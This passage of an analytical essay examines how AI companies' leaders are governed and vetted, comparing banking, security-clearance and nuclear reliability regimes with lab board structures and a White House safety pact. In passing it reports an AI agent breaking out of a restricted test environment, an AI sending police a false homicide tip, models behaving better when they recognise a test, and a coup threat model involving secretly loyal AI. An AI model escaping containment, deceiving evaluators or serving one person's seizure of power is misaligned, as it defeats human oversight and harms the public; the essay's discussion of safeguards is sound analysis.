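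Altman also ruled out a stock market listing in 2026, saying the company's safety work made it an "ill-advised moment" (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*). The delay may cost OpenAI's investors and employees money, but it doesn't reduce its leaders' control, and it lets them avoid public shareholders' questions for a while longer.

### Limits that bind nobody yet

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. They presented the limits as a way to preserve humanity's control over its future. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people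 AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

They argued that without shared rules, cautious companies would fall behind. OpenAI had temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, after an AI agent broke out of a restricted test environment, and it said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". It has also published its perplexity figures, which Pachocki admitted would give competitors a clearer picture of its progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, accepts that publishing them was a real sacrifice, but OpenAI has yet to make one for a limit.

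In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures and an offer to collaborate. He also argued that perplexity would make a poor limit by itself. Companies measure it after the first stage of training, so it doesn't reflect what models learn in the second stage, reinforcement learning, where they practise tasks such as writing code. A company could stay under the limit and still make its models more capable by doing more reinforcement learning. These objections are sensible, and a company that wanted to avoid any limit could raise them too.

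Kaplan describes the original proposal as one that each company could adopt on its own. OpenAI could therefore name its first limit now. Amodei's proposals from September also depend on the whole industry acting together, as Umoh observes. Competitors who agree to slow down may also break antitrust law. Amodei wrote that the companies would need a waiver, while Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging an illegal agreement.

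The companies have struggled even with smaller steps. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that the two came close to an agreement. Ehsan (2026) says the deal fell through at the contract stage, in an article on an investment site titled *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*. Anthropic can carry out another of its plans without OpenAI. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it says it will bring in outside evaluators and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams, which outsiders will be able to verify.

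### Motive, changed facts or competition

Companies usually explain a broken promise by saying the facts have changed, and sometimes they are right. Altman now thinks OpenAI's 2019 worries about releasing GPT-2, an early language model, were misplaced. But if new facts were the main cause, companies should tighten their promises about as often as they loosen them. OpenAI did become stricter in 2026 after its agents misbehaved. However, the profit cap, the weapons pledge and Anthropic's promise to pause all became looser, each when keeping it would have helped competitors or put off investors.

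Competition explains these cases better. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have very different leaders and owners, yet all three dropped promises and gave much the same reason, that others were going ahead anyway. Herbst (2026) argues in *The Clause That Can't Fire* that the companies race because they fear one another, and that their newer fear of AI itself has not displaced that fear. If almost anyone in these jobs would have broken the same promises, breaking them reveals little about the people who did.

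A power motive could also explain the pattern. Altman has kept his promise about money, while OpenAI's leaders tried to end nonprofit control and left the promise to assist a rival out of their new principles. A preference for power over money would lead to this behavior, but competition would too, because control of the company affects the race and a chief executive's personal shares don't. Boards, investors and governments also influence what a company does, so its broken promises are weaker evidence about any one leader than that leader's own sacrifices are.

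Leaders' responses to laws that would also bind their rivals can help separate the two explanations. A leader who breaks promises only because of competition should welcome such laws. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, saying that the federal government should make the rules. Anthropic said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Musk supported the bill. One bill is weak evidence, since a well-meaning leader may oppose a badly written law.

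A better test would be a promise that reduces a leader's control without slowing the company down. For example, a chief executive could agree to let directors he did not choose decide each year whether he should stay. Rivals would gain nothing from that, so competition would not excuse a refusal. Leaders have clearly kept some promises under pressure, such as Altman's refusal of shares, Anthropic's limits on military use and OpenAI's release standards, but none of the promises they kept required a leader to risk being replaced by somebody equally capable.

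## How institutions vet their leaders, and what AI labs do

A British bank cannot appoint a chief executive until a regulator has approved the candidate. Governments also vet people who handle secrets or nuclear weapons. These checks are the closest working models for screening the leaders of AI companies.

### Three vetting regimes

Britain introduced its Senior Managers Regime for banks in 2016, after a parliamentary commission found that top bankers had escaped responsibility for failures under their command. US agencies use the same 13 guidelines to decide who may see classified information. The US Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program covers people who work with nuclear weapons or the material used to make them.

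| | Senior Managers Regime | US security clearance | Human Reliability Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Chief executives, chairs and other top managers of banks and most other financial firms | Roughly 4 million officials, soldiers and contractors | People with access to nuclear weapons or weapons material |
| Evidence | Criminal record check, six years of employers' references, sometimes an interview | Long questionnaire, police and credit records, interviews with acquaintances, a polygraph for some posts | High-level clearance, medical and psychological evaluation, drug and alcohol tests, supervisor's report |
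| How often | Before appointment, then yearly by the firm | Before access, then continuous record checks | Yearly, with random tests in between |
| Who decides | Financial Conduct Authority or Bank of England | The government agency | A Department of Energy official |
| Appeal | Independent tribunal | Panel or hearing within government (courts rarely review the merits) | Hearing within the department |

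British regulators ask whether a candidate is honest, competent and financially sound. They refuse very few people, but firms usually withdraw a doubtful application first, so the number of refusals does not show how many unsuitable candidates the regime keeps out. When the Bank of England reviewed the regime in 2020, nearly all the firms it surveyed thought that behaviour had improved, but they were describing their own managers.

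The regime's best-known case involves Jes Staley, who became chief executive of Barclays shortly before the regime began. In 2016 he had the bank's security staff try to identify who had written an anonymous letter criticising someone he had hired. Regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018 for a lack of due care, but did not find that he lacked integrity, and he kept his job. In 2023 the Financial Conduct Authority banned him from senior posts for misleading it about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Staley denied misleading it, but a tribunal upheld the ban in 2025. Regulators punished him far more severely for dishonesty than for trying to unmask a critic, although the latter is better evidence of how a leader might use power.

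The American security clearance guidelines cover debt, foreign relatives, heavy drinking and false answers on the questionnaire, among other things. Many of them exist because a foreign spy could bribe or blackmail someone who has debts or a secret. The checks have missed some serious cases, including Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who passed two polygraph tests while selling secrets to Moscow.

In 2003 the US National Research Council calculated how well a polygraph would screen 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. On generous assumptions about its accuracy, a test strict enough to catch 8 of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. No equally accurate test exists for the intrinsic power motive. If one did, false positives would make up a smaller share of the people it flagged, because the motive is probably much more common among candidates for chief executive than spying is among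 officials.

The Human Reliability Program relies more on what colleagues notice. They must report signs such as deceit, aggression or unusual stress, and a supervisor can take someone off nuclear work at once while others investigate. In 1975 a similar programme in the armed forces removed about 5,000 of its 120,000 members. Nobody knows how many accidents that prevented. The most useful feature for a board is that people are vetted again every year, since power can change an honest leader, as it did in Bendahan's experiment.

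### Powerful people whom nobody vets

All three regimes screen mainly for dishonesty, debt, exposure to coercion and instability, and hardly at all for a desire for power. The clearance guidelines come closest, since they cover efforts to overthrow the government. The nuclear programme might catch a bully, because it counts aggression towards colleagues as a warning sign, but a courteous manager who wants to control everything would pass. Checks for debt and coercion would also have missed Russell's Baron Holstein, who lived too simply to run up debts and blackmailed others.

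One reason for the omission is that a fair process needs facts that people can dispute. If a regulator rejects a candidate over an unpaid debt, the candidate can show a tribunal the receipt, but it is hard to imagine a document that would prove someone is not motivated by power.

British banking rules instead restrict the roles and shareholdings that give people power. The same person cannot normally be both chair and chief executive of a bank. Anyone who wants to acquire 10% or more of a bank also needs the regulator's approval, even if they don't plan to work there. A similar approval rule would matter in AI, where several founders hold power through their voting rights as much as through their jobs.

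American vetting systems also exempt some of the people with the most power. Neither the president nor members of Congress need a security clearance. The president alone can order a nuclear attack but does not have to pass the reliability checks required of the officers who would launch the missiles. Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty in 1973, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him.

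### Who can dismiss the head of an AI company

No regulator has to approve the head of an AI company. The table shows who has the formal power to remove each of them.

| Company | Run by | Who can dismiss him | Who chooses those people |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | The company's board | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | The company's board | A trust picks four of the seven directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three |
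| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | The management of Google and its parent company, Alphabet | Alphabet's board, elected by shareholders (Larry Page and Sergey Brin have just over half the votes) |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | The company's board | Shareholders (Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes) |
| xAI | Elon Musk | The board of SpaceX, which owns xAI | Shareholders (Musk has extra voting power) |

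Hassabis is the only one of the five with an ordinary boss. A screen of laboratory heads would therefore miss the people with the most power over DeepMind, including Page and Brin, who no longer run Google day to day. Zuckerberg holds 60% of the votes at Meta, according to the investment platform Webull. If Meta's directors dismissed him, he could vote them out and have their successors reinstate him.

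OpenAI's chief executive is easier to remove, at least formally. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general that lets the OpenAI Foundation appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. The foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. If the committee does not intervene, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

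Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Altman sat on both when the restructuring took effect. Two directors are more separate from the business. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Even so, directors can lose in practice, as they did after they dismissed Altman in 2023.

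Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company, and their single "Class T" share lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which the trust would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three.

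The trust's appointees became a majority of the board in 2026, when Anthropic announced that Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, had joined. But another appointee resigned in May, and the trust had still not replaced him by early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong. This left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with Amodei entitled to break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. The trustees had weakened their own check on him by leaving the seat empty, since he could have decided a tied vote on almost anything except, presumably, his own dismissal.

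When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, a company owned by its seven founders received a single "Class F" share. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not pick, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to use the share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

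### Do these structures change what companies do?

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, compares three ways of organising an AI company. Google is an ordinary for-profit company, OpenAI has moved from a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation, and Anthropic combines a public benefit corporation with a trust. Lévesque concludes that all three favour money when it conflicts with their mission, because AI is so expensive to develop. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

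This is too strong as a rule, because Anthropic put billions of dollars of revenue at risk when it refused the Pentagon's terms. But Anthropic's executives made that decision with no known involvement from the trust, so the refusal is poor evidence that the trust works. Lévesque's argument is also awkward for people who want to free AI companies from investors. Investors restrain a chief executive too, if only for the sake of profit, so founders' own motives matter more when a company protects them from the market.

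### Checking staff for spies

AI companies vet people mainly to keep out spies. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, summarises a *Financial Times* investigation of their precautions. Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff, and said it vets personnel strictly. It has also warned investors about applicants who use false identities. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and divides its offices into areas with different access rules. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit the building where its superintelligence researchers work.

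Outsiders who write about vetting also focus mostly on espionage. Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* that American laboratories can keep recruiting the best foreign researchers if they match the checks to the risk.

None of the five companies has published a procedure for screening its leaders' motives, though their boards may discuss the subject in private, as OpenAI's did in 2023. The precautions they have published protect the company from disloyal employees, but would do little to protect anyone from a chief executive whose employees are loyal. They could even make matters worse, because a chief executive could use a team that watches for leaks to find a whistleblower, as Staley tried to do with Barclays' security staff.

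### What executives signed at the White House

On 29 September 2026, six executives and President Trump signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the executives as Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The executives agreed to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check that they work, and have a committee of each company's board review the results. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) adds that the companies should monitor what their models can do and give staff enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems.

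The agreement covers the behaviour of AI models and mentions no check on the people in charge of them. It also leaves the auditors' findings with the companies. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), a critical commentary, points out that no public authority receives the reports or can impose penalties. At Meta, the auditor will therefore report to directors who need Zuckerberg's votes to keep their seats.

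The standard the auditors apply may be a bigger problem. They are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A model that its designers had secretly trained to obey one executive would pass. Auditors could avoid this by testing each model against rules the company had already published.

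Trump called the commitment "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people might oversee it, but announced no way of enforcing it. The White House was firmer about incident reporting after Anthropic later disclosed that its AI had sent police a false tip about a homicide, telling companies that reporting such incidents was "not optional" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*). The agreement says its steps might later become law. If they do, legislators could require auditors to send their reports to someone the chief executive cannot replace.

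### Safeguards that work whatever the motive

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought in April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue for structural safeguards. They argue that in the past nobody could seize power without help from many people, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse, but that advanced AI might do those people's work.

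"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three dangers. A leader could replace human staff with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems, including military ones, that other people later rely on. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to AI abilities useful in a coup, such as hacking or planning, while everyone else had weaker systems.

They recommend that companies write rules forbidding AI to help with a coup, check models for secret loyalties, be open about what the models can do and how the company uses its computing power, and give several independent groups access to the most powerful abilities. They say governments should require these measures, increase their own oversight and involve legislators and courts in it, and avoid depending on a single supplier for military AI.

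Some checks on AI models may be easier than checking a person's motives. An auditor can put a model through thousands of invented situations and compare its answers, which nobody can do with a chief executive. But a model that recognises a test may behave better during it, so auditors would face some of the same difficulties that boards have when vetting candidates.

Divided authority is a much older safeguard. American missile crews need two officers to launch, so one rogue officer cannot launch alone. An AI company could require two executives from different departments to approve any change to its most powerful model, and keep a record that neither can alter. This would not stop two executives working together, or a chief executive who could dismiss either one for refusing.

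Whistleblowers can expose what a formal check misses. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 large American corporate frauds in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees revealed 17% of the frauds, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission. But 82% of the employees whose names became public said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed.

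A California law that took effect in January 2026 protects certain safety staff at AI companies when they report catastrophic risks, and requires the largest companies to provide an anonymous reporting channel. The law defines these risks by deaths, injuries and damage on a very large scale, so a report that a chief executive was quietly filling the board with friends would probably not qualify.

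### How much does motive still matter?

If safeguards work well, a board loses less by misjudging a candidate. Invented figures can show how much less. In the earlier example, 20% of candidates had the intrinsic power motive, and a screen caught 70% of them while wrongly flagging 20% of the others. Suppose the board appoints only people the screen clears, half of power-motivated leaders would try to take power they shouldn't have, and other leaders never would. Suppose also that good safeguards stop three-quarters of attempts. The table shows the chance that a leader succeeds in taking such power.

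| | No screen | With the screen |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 10.0% | 4.3% |
| Safeguards that hold | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Safeguards that half of those who try can first remove | 6.3% | 2.7% |

In this example, safeguards that stay in place reduce the danger more than the screen does, and the screen then adds only 1.4 percentage points of protection. This supports people who would rather improve institutions than judge characters. But if leaders can often remove the safeguards, the screen adds 3.6 points. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how easily a determined leader can change the safeguards.

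Mila Versteeg and colleagues (2020) studied presidents around the world who had reached the end of their permitted terms since 2000, and found that at least a third had tried to stay in power. Most of these tried to amend the constitution, while others put a loyal successor in office or persuaded courts to reinterpret the constitution. Few ignored it openly. Public resistance stopped more of these attempts than judges did.

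AI companies have also changed the rules that limit their leaders. OpenAI tried to end its nonprofit's control and gave up only after state officials intervened. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked those officials to loosen the 2025 agreement, should the company's structure deter investors when it lists on the stock market. That is speculation, and OpenAI would again need the officials' consent.

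Anthropic's founders needed shareholders' consent for their new voting power and asked for it before the IPO, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Previously, common shareholders elected two directors and investors with preferred shares elected one. The founders can now decide all three seats. The trust still picks four directors, so most of the power the founders gained came from investors.

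But the trust's position changed too. Before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could end it. Now, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders can overrule it if the employees vote with them. The trust's independence would matter precisely when it and the founders disagree.

The founders have a reasonable defence. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* points out that without special votes, they would have had little say once the public owned shares. Investors might then have pressed them to take more risks. Sharing the votes among seven people also divides authority, because Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, would need at least two of the others to agree with them.

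The Class F share is unusually interesting evidence of motive because it carries votes but no money. Lichtenberg notes that it would let each founder keep a say in the controlling vote after giving away as much as 98% of their stock. The founders have therefore arranged to keep their pledge to charity without giving up control. Either a group that cared only about the mission or one that loved power might do this.

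The founders could have made their motives clearer by giving the extra votes to the trust, which already existed to protect the mission. Their registration statement calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. They may be right, since they understand the technology better than trustees whose experience is mostly in public policy, health and science, but almost every founder who wants to keep control believes something similar.

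A board could make its rules hardest to change for the people they restrain. For example, a chief executive could run the company but have no vote on how directors are chosen, and changing that process could require an outsider's consent, as it does at OpenAI. If a leader requests such a change, the board should ask who would lose power and whether a narrower change would solve the same problem.

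### Who would screen the screeners?

People who judge a leader's motives have power too, and may abuse it. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission stripped the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer of his security clearance, which ended his influence over nuclear policy. The commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, was a personal enemy who had helped bring the case, and its lawyers benefited from illegal recordings of Oppenheimer's conversations with his own lawyer. The government cancelled the decision in 2022, 55 years after his death, because the process had been unfair. The commission was testing loyalty, on which there was at least some factual evidence. A hostile screener would find it much easier to abuse a test of whether somebody loves power.

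The job of choosing who may run an AI company might also attract the wrong people, such as those who enjoy deciding other people's futures, even if they don't want to run a company themselves.

Anthropic's trustees come closest to having the job of vetting leaders at an AI company, because they choose most of the board, which can dismiss the chief executive. Trustees must have no financial stake in the company, which guards against greed, but Anthropic has not published any test of whether they want power. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and trustees now choose their own successors. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, called this arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in an interview with Stokel-Walker. Daniela Amodei sits on the board's nominating committee. The stock exchange's rules allow this because Anthropic qualifies for an exemption for companies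 under a single controller.

Governments are an obvious alternative, but their leaders and AI companies may seek influence over each other. Trump said he would consult the industry before naming an official to oversee the White House commitment. Brockman and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with the president, according to The Straits Times. The donation was legal, and there is no evidence that it affected the commitment, but it would make it harder for the public to trust the administration's opinion of an OpenAI executive. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been planning their own standards body, which Görgen says could begin work by early 2027. Its members would be judging one another, and each would have a motive to hurt rivals or return favours.

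Every arrangement relies on somebody's judgement, but a screener with little power is less dangerous. British regulators have to give reasons for rejecting a banker, and an independent tribunal can overturn the decision. A panel that screened AI leaders could work similarly. One group could gather evidence, another could advise the board, and a third could hear appeals. Members could serve a single short term and promise not to work for any AI company for some years afterwards. They could be chosen by lottery from among qualified people, as could the members of a safety committee.

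Companies could start by publishing their existing rules. In October, loops pointed out that the public couldn't read the agreement that governs Anthropic's trust or a separate voting agreement that might limit how the trust uses its votes. Without these documents, outsiders can't tell how free the trustees are to dismiss the people who chose the first trustees.
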